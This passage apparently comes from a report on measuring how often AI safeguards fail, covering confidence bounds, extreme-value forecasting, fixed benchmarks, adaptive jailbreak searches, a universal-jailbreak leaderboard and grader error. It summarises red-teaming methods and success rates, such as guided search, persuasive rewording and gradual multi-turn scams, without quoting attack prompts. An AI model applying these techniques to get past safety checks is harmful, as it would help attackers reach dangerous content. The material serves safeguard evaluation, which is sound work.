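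A clean test contains no information about *ρ*, because every group has the same result. The tester must estimate it from earlier tests or assume the worst and count each request only once. When there are some failures, resampling whole groups is a good alternative. *TAF-MED* (2026), a study of chatbots' refusals in three-turn conversations about self-treatment, resamples its scenarios 5,000 times, keeping all the turns and models' responses for each scenario together, and calculates the interval from the spread of the results. Resampling doesn't work after a clean test, because every resample is also clean and the interval would run from zero to zero.

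#### Changing the system or stopping early

Developers normally fix the failures they find. This is good for safety, but it changes the system that the test was measuring. Suppose a developer requires 300 clean attempts in a row, patches the system after each failure and starts counting again. If none of the patches works and the failure rate stays at 1%, the developer will still reach 300 clean attempts in a row after about 1,900 attempts on average. Reporting only the last 300 would be misleading.

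A patch can also introduce a new fault, which Littlewood and Strigini note could be of any size. They see no way to rule this out except to run the repaired software for a long time without a failure caused by the fix. Deployed safeguards change frequently. Anthropic retrained its biology classifier for Fable 5 within about two months of release, so a clean test result from June would not automatically apply to the version in use in August.

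The usual confidence intervals assume a number of attempts fixed in advance, so they are unreliable when a tester checks the results after every attempt and stops when they look good. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses bounds that remain valid whenever sampling stops. Its method keeps drawing answers to one prompt until it can establish with 95% confidence whether the error rate is acceptable, or uses up a fixed budget. Safeguard testers could use the same kind of bound, though they would need somewhat more attempts than in a fixed-length test.

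### Trying the same request again

Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so a request that they refuse nine times may get an answer on the tenth. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

With *p* = 0.001 and *k* = 1,000, the probability of at least one success is 63%. The expected number of successes is one, but some attackers will get two or three and 37% will get none.

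This calculation requires every request to have the same probability of causing a failure. Suppose instead that 1% of requests cause a failure with probability 0.1 and the rest never do. The average is again 0.001, so a test that sends each request once could not distinguish the two systems, even though their failure rates would differ greatly if attackers kept repeating the same request.

| Attempts on each request | Requests that fail at least once, if all have *p* = 0.001 | If 1% have *p* = 0.1 and the rest zero |
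|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.65% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.0% |

The difference matters most to an attacker who needs particular answers. A poisoner who needs ten specific steps would get them from the first system after about 10,000 attempts on average. He would get them from the second system only if all ten requests were among the vulnerable 1%. Someone who wants to embarrass the company with any harmful answer would have a 63% chance of success against either system by sending 1,000 different requests once each.

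*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested which pattern real models follow, using 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak and five fairly small models with public weights. For each request to each model, the study compared the single answer produced by always choosing the most likely next token with 10,000 randomly sampled answers.

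| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

These results fall between the two hypothetical systems. If every request to Llama 3.1 had even a 0.1% chance of a harmful answer, 10,000 samples per request would have included one for practically all of them, yet 26% never produced one. By the rule of three, each of those has a failure rate below about 0.03% per attempt. The low rates also depend on the exact wording. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request in 25 ordinary ways, with no attempt at a jailbreak. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated chance of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19% with the worst rewording.

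The models in this experiment had no safeguards beyond their trained refusals. Layered safeguards might block many of the rare harmful answers, and closing accounts after a few flags limits how many attempts one person can make. But the results are still a strong reason not to rely on one answer per request. Qwen and Llama 3.1 tie in the table's first column, and their order changes as the number of samples grows.

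### Estimating rare failures with fewer samples

Sampling 10,000 answers to every request is expensive. Angell and colleagues reduced the cost with importance sampling, an older statistical method for rare events. They make a deliberately less safe version of the model, sample its answers and correct for the fact that it gives harmful ones too often. An answer that the altered version is 1,000 times as likely to give as the original counts as only a thousandth of a failure. If *x*₁ to *x*ₖ are the sampled answers, the estimate is:

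(1/*k*) × Σ [P(*xᵢ*) / Q(*xᵢ*)] × *h*(*xᵢ*).

Here P is the original model's probability of giving the answer, Q is the altered model's, and *h* is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. With 500 samples, Angell and colleagues could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000. If 500 samples from the original model had included no harmful answers, they would only have given an upper bound of 0.6%.

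The method requires access to the model's weights, so an outside tester can't apply it to most commercial systems. It also works badly if the altered model fails in different ways from the original, because the altered model may then never produce the original's harmful answers. A developer could in principle extend the estimate to cover the output classifier by counting only the harmful answers that the classifier would pass.

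#### From a small test to a large deployment

Even a precise estimate for each test request does not cover the requests people will send later. A deployed system may receive a million times as many requests as a test contains, and some will be worse than anything the tester tried. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the worst requests in a small test to forecast the worst in a much larger set.

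The forecast starts from each request's elicitation probability, the chance that the request produces the behaviour in question on a single attempt. In a test of 1,000 requests, the tester can see what probability the top 1% exceed and roughly what the top 0.1% exceed. The forecast requires the value for the top 0.001%, which is about the highest probability one would expect among 100,000 requests.

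Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the highest flood in a century, suggests how to extend the trend. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, *ψ* = −log(−log *p*). Under fairly general conditions, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score becomes close to a straight line at the high end:

log(share of requests scoring above *ψ*) ≈ *aψ* + *b*, with *a* negative.

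The method fits *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test, then extends the line. Along this line, each tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies log *p* by the same factor. The next table gives a hypothetical example in which that factor is two-thirds.

| Number of requests | Exponent of the worst elicitation probability | Probability | How the tester knows |
|---|---|---|---|
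| 100 | −6 | one in a million | measured |
| 1,000 | −4 | one in 10,000 | measured |
| 10,000 | −2.67 | 0.2% | forecast |
| 100,000 | −1.78 | 1.7% | forecast |

A test of 1,000 requests with one answer each would almost certainly have found no failures here, but someone who sent 100,000 requests could expect to find a request that works about once every 60 times it is tried.

#### How accurate the forecasts were

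Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, generated 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts using 100 to 1,000 of these requests and checked the forecasts against sets of 10,000 to 90,000. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both from before safety training. To save computation, in most experiments they measured the probability that the model would produce one fixed harmful sentence.

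When they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% over all the sizes they tried. The average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4. If the 72% and the 1.7 describe the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. The average absolute error was still less than 0.02 because most of the probabilities were tiny.

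Underestimates are the dangerous errors because they give false reassurance. The extreme-value method underestimated the worst request 34% of the time, and the simpler method 72%. Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller, more realistic experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling whole answers and checking them for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time. The method is useful for deciding where to test further but seems too unreliable to justify releasing a dangerous model.

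The forecasts also assume that deployment requests come from the same distribution as the test requests. Jones and colleagues model attackers who send many prompts of one kind without learning from the responses, and they acknowledge that real adversaries may adapt. An attacker who adapts can reach the worst requests much sooner than random sampling would. The experiments covered at most a thousandfold increase in scale, though Jones and colleagues think the method would extend to billions of requests. Going from 1,000 requests to a billion is a millionfold increase, and a straight line fitted to ten points could easily be inaccurate when extended that far.

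Angell and colleagues later applied extreme value theory to their own estimates and found that a 30% sample of their reworded requests predicted the worst cases in the other 70% well. They split the rewordings at random, so nearly every request would have had versions in both groups. The experiment therefore shows that the method can predict the worst cases among new wordings of familiar requests, which is easier than predicting them for new requests.

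### A bound over conversations

Defining the attacker as a random process is one way to satisfy the assumptions behind an exact interval. In *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?*, Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) use a framework called C3LLM to do this for conversations. They took 68 harmful goals from a public test set, 28 in chemistry and biology and 40 in cybercrime. For each goal, they generated 100 related but less harmful questions and linked those with similar meanings.

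A program then draws conversations of five questions by a fixed rule. In one version it picks questions at random and sometimes adds a known jailbreak. In two others it follows links between similar questions. An adaptive version tends to move closer to the harmful goal after an answer and further away after a refusal. Each draw is independent, so the exact binomial interval applies. The 100 questions allow about nine billion conversations, but that number doesn't affect the interval's width, which depends on how many conversations the tester samples.

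Wang and colleagues sampled 50 conversations for each combination of goal, rule and model. GPT-4o labelled each conversation by whether any answer in it was harmful, so labelling errors affect the intervals. The table gives the median lower and upper limits for some of the combinations.

| Model | Chemistry and biology, adaptive | Cybercrime, random with jailbreak | Cybercrime, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
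| Nova Premier | 0.5–13.7% | 0–7.1% | 0–7.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.1–10.6% | 2.8–20.5% | 19.5–46.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 10.1–33.7% | 8.6–31.4% | 31.8–60.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.6–40.3% | 37.4–66.3% | 39.3–68.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 21.2–48.8% | 72.1–93.5% | 54.3–81.3% |
| Mistral Large | 45.2–73.5% | 65.2–89.2% | 56.5–83.0% |

The high lower limits are convincing evidence of weakness. For a typical cybercrime goal, more than 70% of the random conversations with DeepSeek-R1 would produce a harmful answer, which is enough to conclude without a larger test that this model's refusals were inadequate. The low upper limits are much less informative. Nova Premier's upper limit of 7.1% is the lowest that 50 conversations can give, since it corresponds to no failures.

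The two cybercrime columns show how much a bound depends on the chosen attacker. Claude Sonnet 4 did much worse against the adaptive rule than against random questions, while DeepSeek-R1 did worse against the random questions with jailbreaks. Wang and colleagues correctly describe their method as a guarantee over a vast space of conversations, but they built that space, and neither interval covers a person who asks questions outside the set of 100 or who has a better strategy.

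Each model also has 272 intervals, one for each of the 68 goals under each of the four rules. If these are 95% intervals, up to about 14 could miss the true value by chance. A developer who wanted 95% confidence in all of them at once would need to make each one wider or sample more conversations.

The framework improves on asking each question once. For DeepSeek-R1 in cybercrime, the lower limit exceeded the single-question failure rate by more than five percentage points in 157 of the 160 combinations. It exceeded the failure rate from fixed five-question conversations by that margin in only 22 of them. Most of the apparent gain therefore seems to come from testing conversations rather than from the statistics.

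### Older limits on testing for very rare failures

The same arithmetic applies to certifying aircraft software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a flight system whose probability of failure on a ten-hour mission must be no more than one in a billion. Their formula for the chance of at least one failure in *n* inputs, where each input causes a failure with probability *p*, is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, the same as for repeated attacks. A system that only just met the requirement would run for about ten billion hours on average before failing.

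| Copies under test | Expected wait for one failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Finding and fixing bugs doesn't avoid the problem. Butler and Finelli took data from a program whose failure rate had fallen as programmers removed its first six bugs, and extended the trend. On that trend, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because bugs that cause frequent failures show up early, and the remaining ones rarely cause failures and are hard to find. In one set of data from large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of operation.

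Chatbots are easier to test in one respect, because testers can send them many prompts in parallel. Butler and Finelli found that testers can measure very high reliability when a system handles few inputs in service and they can run through those inputs quickly. Angell and colleagues drew 3.13 million answers from each model, which by number alone would be enough for a bound of one in a million. But those answers came from only 313 requests, and if the true failure rate were one in a million, a grader that was wrong once in 10,000 times would have produced far more false failures than real ones. So the main obstacle for chatbots is usually making the attacks varied and realistic enough, which more computing power does not solve.

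#### What earlier evidence can add

A developer rarely knows nothing about a system before testing it. Bayesian statistics provides a way to combine earlier evidence with test results by starting from a prior, a statement of how plausible each failure rate is. Littlewood and Strigini show that if an observer starts from nearly complete ignorance and a program then runs for *t*₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another *t* hours is:

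*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

After 1,000 clean hours, there is thus only an even chance of another 1,000 without failure. A more confident prior gives a better result, but mainly because of what the observer already believed. In one of their examples, someone who wants a median time to failure of a million hours but is willing to test for only a thousand essentially has to believe in the million hours before starting.

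Littlewood and Strigini looked for evidence that could justify such a strong belief. A good record with similar products helps, but nobody has a reliable measure of how similar two programs are. Even if a company's last ten products all met their target, an observer who started with no prior knowledge should give the next one an 11/12 chance of meeting its target. Building a system from several independently written versions also has limited benefit, because inputs that are difficult for one version tend to be difficult for the others. Layers of safeguards may fail together for the same reason. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that combining all these sources of evidence increases confidence, but not nearly to the levels that some safety-critical systems require.

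The later international safety standard IEC 61508 is similarly cautious. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, it highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software but acknowledges that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

Earlier evidence is still valuable at more modest levels. Suppose a developer has good reason to think that an updated stack fails 0.01% of the time, but sees a 10% chance that the update broke something and raised the rate to 1%. After 300 clean and representative attempts, the chance of a break falls to about 0.6%. The expected failure rate falls from about 0.11% to 0.016%, far below the 1% that the rule of three gives for the same test. Most of that reassurance comes from the developer's reasons for believing in 0.01%, which the 300 attempts barely tested. A stack would pass all 300 attempts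 97% of the time if its failure rate were 0.01%, and 99.7% of the time if it were 0.001%.

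## Automated tests: fixed attacks, adaptive attacks and grading

Testers have to automate the work to run thousands of attempts. One program sends attacks from a stored list or generates new ones, and another grades the answers. Large samples are then easy to collect, so the main limits on what testers can conclude are the choice of attacks and the accuracy of the grading.

### How a fixed benchmark works

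A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a fixed scoring rule, so that different people can run the same test on different systems. Scale AI's *Fortress* describes one made for safeguards, called FORTRESS (Frontier Risk Evaluation for National Security and Public Safety). Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, asked experienced red teamers to write just over 1,000 adversarial prompts and published 500 of them. The prompts concern mass-casualty weapons and explosives, political violence and terrorism, and criminal and financial activity. Each prompt is a single message.

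Every adversarial prompt is paired with a harmless prompt on a similar subject. For example, a prompt for a plan to repeat a known crime might be paired with a prompt for a history of that crime. A model that refuses anything related to the subject does well on the adversarial prompt and badly on the harmless one.

For each adversarial prompt, experts wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions about whether a response contains particular actionable information. Three models (o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro) answer these questions for each response, and the majority decides each one. The response's risk score is the percentage of questions decided as yes, and the tested model's overall score is the average over all adversarial prompts. GPT-4o mini separately counts how many harmless prompts the tested model refused.

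| Model | Average risk score | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.96 | 21.07% |
| o3 | 16.01 | 7.42% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 27.61 | 2.52% |
| GPT-4o | 47.18 | 1.68% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 74.39 | 0.49% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet has the lowest risk score of these five, but its margin of error overlaps with o3's and it refused nearly three times as many harmless prompts. Most developers would probably prefer o3's result.

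The same average risk score can correspond to different attack success rates. A score of 20 could mean that an attacker got everything they sought from one prompt in five and nothing from the rest, or that they got a fifth of what they sought from every prompt. An attacker who needs a complete procedure would much prefer to face the first system. Calculating a success rate from FORTRESS requires deciding how many "yes" answers count as a success, and that choice could change how the models rank.

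### What a fixed score is good for

A benchmark is a good way to compare systems because every system receives the same prompts. It is even better for regression testing, in which a developer reruns the same test after each change to check whether anything has broken. Suppose harmful answers to 500 fixed attacks rise from 50 to 60 after an update. The two rates, 10% and 12%, each have a margin of error of nearly three percentage points, so comparing them doesn't show whether the update made a difference. But the developer can also look only at the attacks whose result changed. If 15 began to succeed and 5 stopped, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 4% of the time.

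Scores are not comparable if people change the test but keep its name. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses the 500 public FORTRESS prompts without the harmless partners or the yes-or-no questions. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), an adaptation for South Korea, keeps the partners but has as few as one question per prompt. The *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026), from a developer testing its own model, keeps the original design but uses GPT-5.6 Luna as the only grader. In that test, adding the developer's standard system message (fixed instructions that precede every conversation) cut the risk score from 41.6 to 33.0. A reader therefore needs to know the grader and the exact configuration before comparing these scores with anyone else's.

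Fixed tests also go out of date. Developers patch attacks that circulate widely, so Timm and colleagues expected word-for-word copies of public jailbreaks to work less well and rewrote them. Scale AI keeps part of FORTRESS private because published prompts can end up in a model's training data. Tests also become too easy as models improve. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 mentions "new, higher-difficulty assessments" of its safeguards.

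A good result on a benchmark becomes less informative as the benchmark ages, but a bad result still reveals an obvious problem because the attacks are widely known. The same applies to the jailbreak benchmark of the industry group MLCommons, which measures how far a system's safety grade falls under such attacks.

### Attacks aimed at the defence

People usually write fixed attacks with an earlier system in mind, but a real attacker can study the current system, see what it blocks and try something else. In *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) built a test pipeline that failed 0% of the time under conventional attacks and 71% under an attack designed for pipelines.

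A larger experiment on commercial models found a similar gap. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) attacked three Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, from cybersecurity to copyright. An uncensored open model served as the attacker. The table gives the share of attempts that at least four of five grading models confirmed as harmful.

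| Kind of attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed transformations of the request | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |
| One persuasive rewording, with no feedback | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Search guided by the target's replies | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

For Opus 4.8, the guided search had a success rate 50 times that of the fixed transformations. Franco made 46,956 attempts with fixed transformations on each of the two older models, enough for a very narrow confidence interval. That test alone would give a precise estimate of a failure rate that few determined attackers would face.

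Most of the guided search's successes came within the first one or two rounds of revision. Each search counts as one attempt in the table, even though it may send many messages, so its rates are per search.

Franco's study does not model production safeguards such as output filters and monitoring, so its rates are not residual failure rates for Anthropic's products. Franco also heads the laboratory that built the attack software. The attacker changed between rounds, and a newer model attacked Fable 5.1, so some of Fable 5.1's poor result may come from a better attacker.

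If a developer uses the same automated attacker for years, the attacker's success rate could fall simply because the target models have become more capable. In *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 500 pairs of attacking and target models, and were concerned that traditional red teaming may stop working once the target is more capable than the attacker.

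#### Models that do not reply

Opus 4.8 replied to 91.0% of Franco's persuasion and guided-search attempts, Fable 5.1 to 76.4% and Fable 5 to 56.1%. Among attempts that received a reply, guided search succeeded at fairly similar rates (10.1% for Opus 4.8, 9.7% for Fable 5 and 12.1% for Fable 5.1), but the success rates for persuasive rewording still differed widely (3.1% for Opus 4.8, 0.7% for Fable 5 and 9.5% for Fable 5.1).

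Franco concludes that much of Fable 5's advantage under guided search comes from declining to engage. This is useful for diagnosing the model, but an attacker who gets no reply has still failed, so the residual failure rate should count every attempt. A better objection is that Fable 5 may also decline to engage with harmless requests. Franco's test includes none, so it cannot show whether it does, but a test with FORTRESS's pairs could.

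### A leaderboard of universal jailbreaks

The July 2026 leaderboard by Timm and colleagues counts universal jailbreaks. It starts from 67 building blocks, mostly adapted from public sources, which can be combined into more than 100 million attacks. A program drew 1,000 combinations at random, spread evenly over 23 basic strategies. One experienced red teamer then chose another 500, also spread evenly over the strategies but using the additions that tend to work. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, anyone could find some of the building blocks with about fifteen minutes of searching.

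The full test has 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemistry, biology, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cybersecurity. Half are technically specific and half are openly malicious. Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so Timm and colleagues tested them in stages. An attack had to succeed on at least 4 of 8 requests in a domain, then on at least 12 of 24 others, before they tried it on all 72. It counted as universal if it succeeded on about 54 of the 72. (They give the cut-off both as "at least" and as more than 75%, a difference of one request.)

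| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal, of 1,000 random attacks | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal, of 500 expert-guided attacks | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Average cost to find one by random search | $58 | $278 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

These totals count each attack once if it is universal in at least one domain. The leaderboard's breakdown by domain counts an attack once for every domain in which it works, so the domain figures add up to more. Because the totals count attacks, dividing them by the number tried gives the share that were universal. On Grok 4.5, 6.3% of the random attacks (95% interval about 5% to 8%) and 77% of the expert's were universal. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 1.8% and 46%.

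The expert mostly made better use of weaknesses that random search had already found. The two methods' success rates followed nearly the same order across the ten combinations of weak model and domain (rank correlation 0.93). The expert's attacks were also more likely than those from random search to work in three or more domains.

The leaderboard can also serve as a regression test. Under expert guidance, Grok 4.3 had ten universal jailbreaks in biology and Grok 4.5 had none, but Grok 4.5 had more universal jailbreaks overall under random search. The earlier Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had no universal jailbreaks in any domain.

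Part of the explanation may be how the companies divide the work between layers. When Timm and colleagues sent the harmful requests without a jailbreak, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro blocked at least 80% of the biology requests before the model generated anything. They blocked almost none of the explosives requests at that stage and relied on the model to refuse. Random search found universal jailbreaks for both models in explosives, but none in biology.

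When Timm and colleagues tested Fable 5 in mid-July, it blocked every harmful request in every domain before the model generated an answer. Anthropic's August update greatly reduced the number of biology questions Fable 5 blocks, so the biology result describes a stricter system than the one people use now. The leaderboard also includes no harmless requests, so it doesn't measure how many false refusals that strictness caused.

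#### What the search costs mean

The $58 and $278 figures are the total spent divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. Timm and colleagues also estimate the cost of finding just one if the attacker tries each candidate on eight requests and tests only the promising ones at length. Depending on the domain, the estimates range from $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and, excluding biology, from $307 to $581 for Gemini.

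When random search found nothing, Timm and colleagues calculated the cost from the highest success rate consistent with that result. The resulting $14,200 is an expected cost, so a lucky attacker could pay much less. If 0.3% of candidates worked, one attacker in ten would find a universal jailbreak within the first 35 candidates. The $14,200 figure is also the same whether or not the attacker screens candidates first, although screening made the search about five to eleven times cheaper on the weaker models. It therefore probably overstates what a sensible attacker would need to spend. The order of the models by cost seems much more reliable than the dollar amounts, and it stayed the same under every setting Timm and colleagues tried.

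#### What the zeros cover

With no universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.3% on the share of this generator's attacks that would count as universal against Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol under the same test. The generator can produce more than 100 million attacks, so this bound still allows for 300,000 universal jailbreaks.

The bound does not cover an attacker who chooses attacks differently from the random generator. On Grok 4.5, the expert used the same building blocks and had twelve times the generator's success rate. The expert's 500 clean attempts don't provide a comparable bound, because they are one person's choices and not a random sample from any population. The bound also doesn't cover attackers who adapt. Timm and colleagues expect attacks that search against the live target to work better on the strongest systems, but they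 left them out because running them across the whole test would have cost too much.

This helps reconcile the leaderboard with Franco's results. Franco reports 620 confirmed harmful answers from Fable 5 and 1,315 from Opus 4.8, two models on which Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak. Franco's program could revise its attack for each request, and a single harmful answer counted as a success. The leaderboard also does not test many of Franco's categories, such as misinformation and insults. In cybersecurity, which both studies cover, guided search succeeded against Fable 5 only 0.6% of the time.

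The search costs are for an attacker who already has the software Timm and colleagues built. Timm and colleagues judged whether answers were specific and relevant, not whether they were accurate or would help someone do harm. Experts also disagreed about some of the chemistry and explosives requests, which may have legitimate uses. These caveats weaken any claim about how dangerous the successful attacks are, but they explain little of the difference of 385 to zero.

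### What graders count as success

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming and found that only five developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. Most of the others took their definition from an earlier dataset or left it to the grading model.

To find out how much this matters, Wan and colleagues had eight graders judge the same answers from two older models, Llama 2 and Llama 3. One author had labelled 1,040 of these answers by hand, 48 as successful attacks and 992 as failures. Sensitivity is the share of real successes that a grader flags, and specificity is the share of real failures that it does not flag. The percentages in the table below are calculated from the paper's counts for six of the graders. Both judges in the table are GPT-4o, with different instructions.

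| Grader | Sensitivity | Specificity | Success rate it reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | – | – | 4.6% |
| Search for refusal phrases | 85% | 97.3% | 6.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 94% | 98.0% | 6.3% |
| HarmBench classifier | 56% | 99.4% | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 27% | 95.5% | 5.6% |
| Judge scoring harm from 1 to 5, no criteria | 67% | 98.4% | 4.6% |
| Yes-or-no judge with stated criteria | 81% | 99.2% | 4.5% |

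The judge that scores harm from 1 to 5 gives exactly the right success rate, 4.6%, but only because its 16 misses and 16 false alarms cancel out. When Wan and colleagues counted only the maximum score as a success, as some papers do, the judge's rate fell to 1.3%. OpenAI Moderation's rate is also close to the correct one, although only 13 of the 58 answers it flagged were real successes.

The choice of grader can also reverse a comparison between models. The human labels gave success rates of 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3, which is no real difference. OpenAI Moderation gave Llama 3 more than twice the success rate of Llama 2, mainly because it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. The HarmBench classifier gave Llama 2 more than twice the success rate of Llama 3, mainly because it missed fake news and fake reviews.

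Not all of this is error. Wan and colleagues distinguish between fulfilling a request and producing something that could cause harm, and an absurd fake news story may only fulfill the request. Their labels come from a single person and reflect one reasonable standard rather than ground truth. For dangerous technical requests, a grader also has to know whether the instructions would work, which many human graders could not judge either.

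#### Panels of judges

Franco's five grading models come from five companies, none of them Anthropic. Of the 6,840 answers that an initial scorer had flagged, GPT-6 Astra Pro confirmed 66.5% and Gemini 3.8 Flash only 20.0%. The ranking of the tested models also depends on how many graders must agree that an attack succeeded. If one is enough, attacks succeed slightly more often against Opus 4.8 (10.4%) than against Fable 5.1 (9.9%). If all five must agree, the order reverses, with 1.4% for Opus 4.8 and 4.1% for Fable 5.1. Fable 5 has the lowest rate at every threshold.

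A panel like this removes false alarms but can't recover successes that the initial scorer missed, because it reviews only the answers that scorer flagged. It also has to read each answer to the end, because in a small manual sample, about a fifth of the confirmed answers opened like refusals or lessons and then supplied the harmful content.

### Correcting for grader errors

If a tester knows a grader's sensitivity and specificity, the observed success rate can be corrected. The grader flags real successes at a rate equal to its sensitivity and real failures at a rate of 1 − specificity. Adding the two groups together and solving for the true rate gives:

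true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose the grader flags 3% of answers and has a specificity of 0.98 and a sensitivity of 0.80. The true rate of successful attacks is then (0.03 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02), or about 1.3%. In 10,000 attempts, about 128 would succeed. The grader would flag about 103 of these, along with about 197 harmless answers, so almost two-thirds of the safeguard's apparent failures would be grading errors.

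If the grader flags only 1%, the formula gives a negative rate. A grader with that specificity should flag about 2% of answers even when no attack succeeds, so a 1% result could come from a perfect safeguard or one that fails occasionally. Even if every flag were correct, the true rate would be only 1.25%. The test can't distinguish between rates below that level, and running more attempts with the same grader would not help.

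The correction also depends on how accurately specificity is estimated. Suppose the 0.98 comes from 500 hand-labelled failures, ten of which the grader wrongly flagged. The 95% interval for ten events runs from about 5 to 18, so the false-alarm rate could be from 1% to 3.7%. With 3% of answers flagged, the true success rate could then be from zero to about 2.6%.

When failures are rare, it is usually better to have people read every flagged answer. Reading 300 out of 10,000 is feasible and removes the false alarms. Finding the misses is harder. In the example, about 26 of the 9,700 unflagged answers are real successes, and a random sample of 1,000 would contain only two or three of them.

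#### When error rates do not transfer

Error rates measured on one set of answers may not apply to another. In Wan and colleagues' experiment, the HarmBench classifier detected 17 of the 22 successful attacks on Llama 2 but 10 of the 26 on Llama 3. If a tester corrected both models' results with the classifier's average error rates, the estimated attack success rates would be 6.9% for Llama 2 and 2.4% for Llama 3. The correction would widen the gap between the models, even though the human labels show almost no gap.

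Timm and colleagues checked their grader against people's labels on 600 answers. It wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failures and missed 23.6% of the successes. These rates would differ in an ordinary run, because the sample deliberately included about equal numbers of flagged and unflagged answers from the two weaker models, Grok and Gemini. Of the 206 unflagged answers from those models, 58 were successes, so the leaderboard's counts for both are probably too low.

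The missed successes are unlikely to explain the zeros. In random samples of 100 answers each from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, people found no successes after a second review. These two models are predecessors of the ones on the leaderboard, so the check is only indirect.

### Conversations instead of single prompts

Each FORTRESS test sends one message and grades one answer, but an attacker can continue the conversation. Anthropic criticised single-prompt tests in a paper of 13 November 2026, according to the Indian newspaper Business Standard. In the paper's example, a user gradually presents a romance scam as an attempt to find a financially secure partner for a recently widowed relative. Each question may look harmless, and the user's intention becomes clear only from the whole conversation.

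Anthropic recommends having one model play the user and respond to the tested model's answers, so that repeated tests can develop differently. The tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point. Anthropic also recommends that evaluators count unnecessary refusals, use new and varied test data, and distinguish tests of how a model behaves from tests of whether a particular change altered its behaviour. Business Standard's account of these recommendations includes no measured failure rates, so it supports the testing method but no conclusion about any model.

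In the C3LLM experiments, conversations exposed many failures that single questions missed. The network-equipment company Cisco also warns that strong results on single prompts can hide much weaker results over several turns. Its *Proprietary Problems* (2026) reports that multi-turn attacks succeeded 7.89% of the time against the best model it tested. In Cisco's tests of Grok 4.1 Fast, turning on reasoning cut the success rate of multi-turn attacks from 88.30% to 43.47%. Cisco sells AI security products and so benefits from finding weaknesses, but that is a weaker reason to doubt a comparison between two settings of the same model.

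Failing a whole conversation for one harmful answer makes sense because an attacker can keep that answer whatever happens next. But this rule also makes wrongful failures more likely as conversations get longer. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, and its errors are independent, it will wrongly fail nearly 10% of harmless ten-turn conversations. Testers should therefore measure the grader's error rates on whole conversations, including long harmless ones.

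Anthropic's paper also warns that grading models may favour longer answers or models from their own company, and may rate an answer as safe because it includes a warning. The simulated user is another source of error. A model that plays the attacker badly will produce many long, harmless conversations, and the failure rate will be low largely because the attacks were weak.

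## How layers fail together

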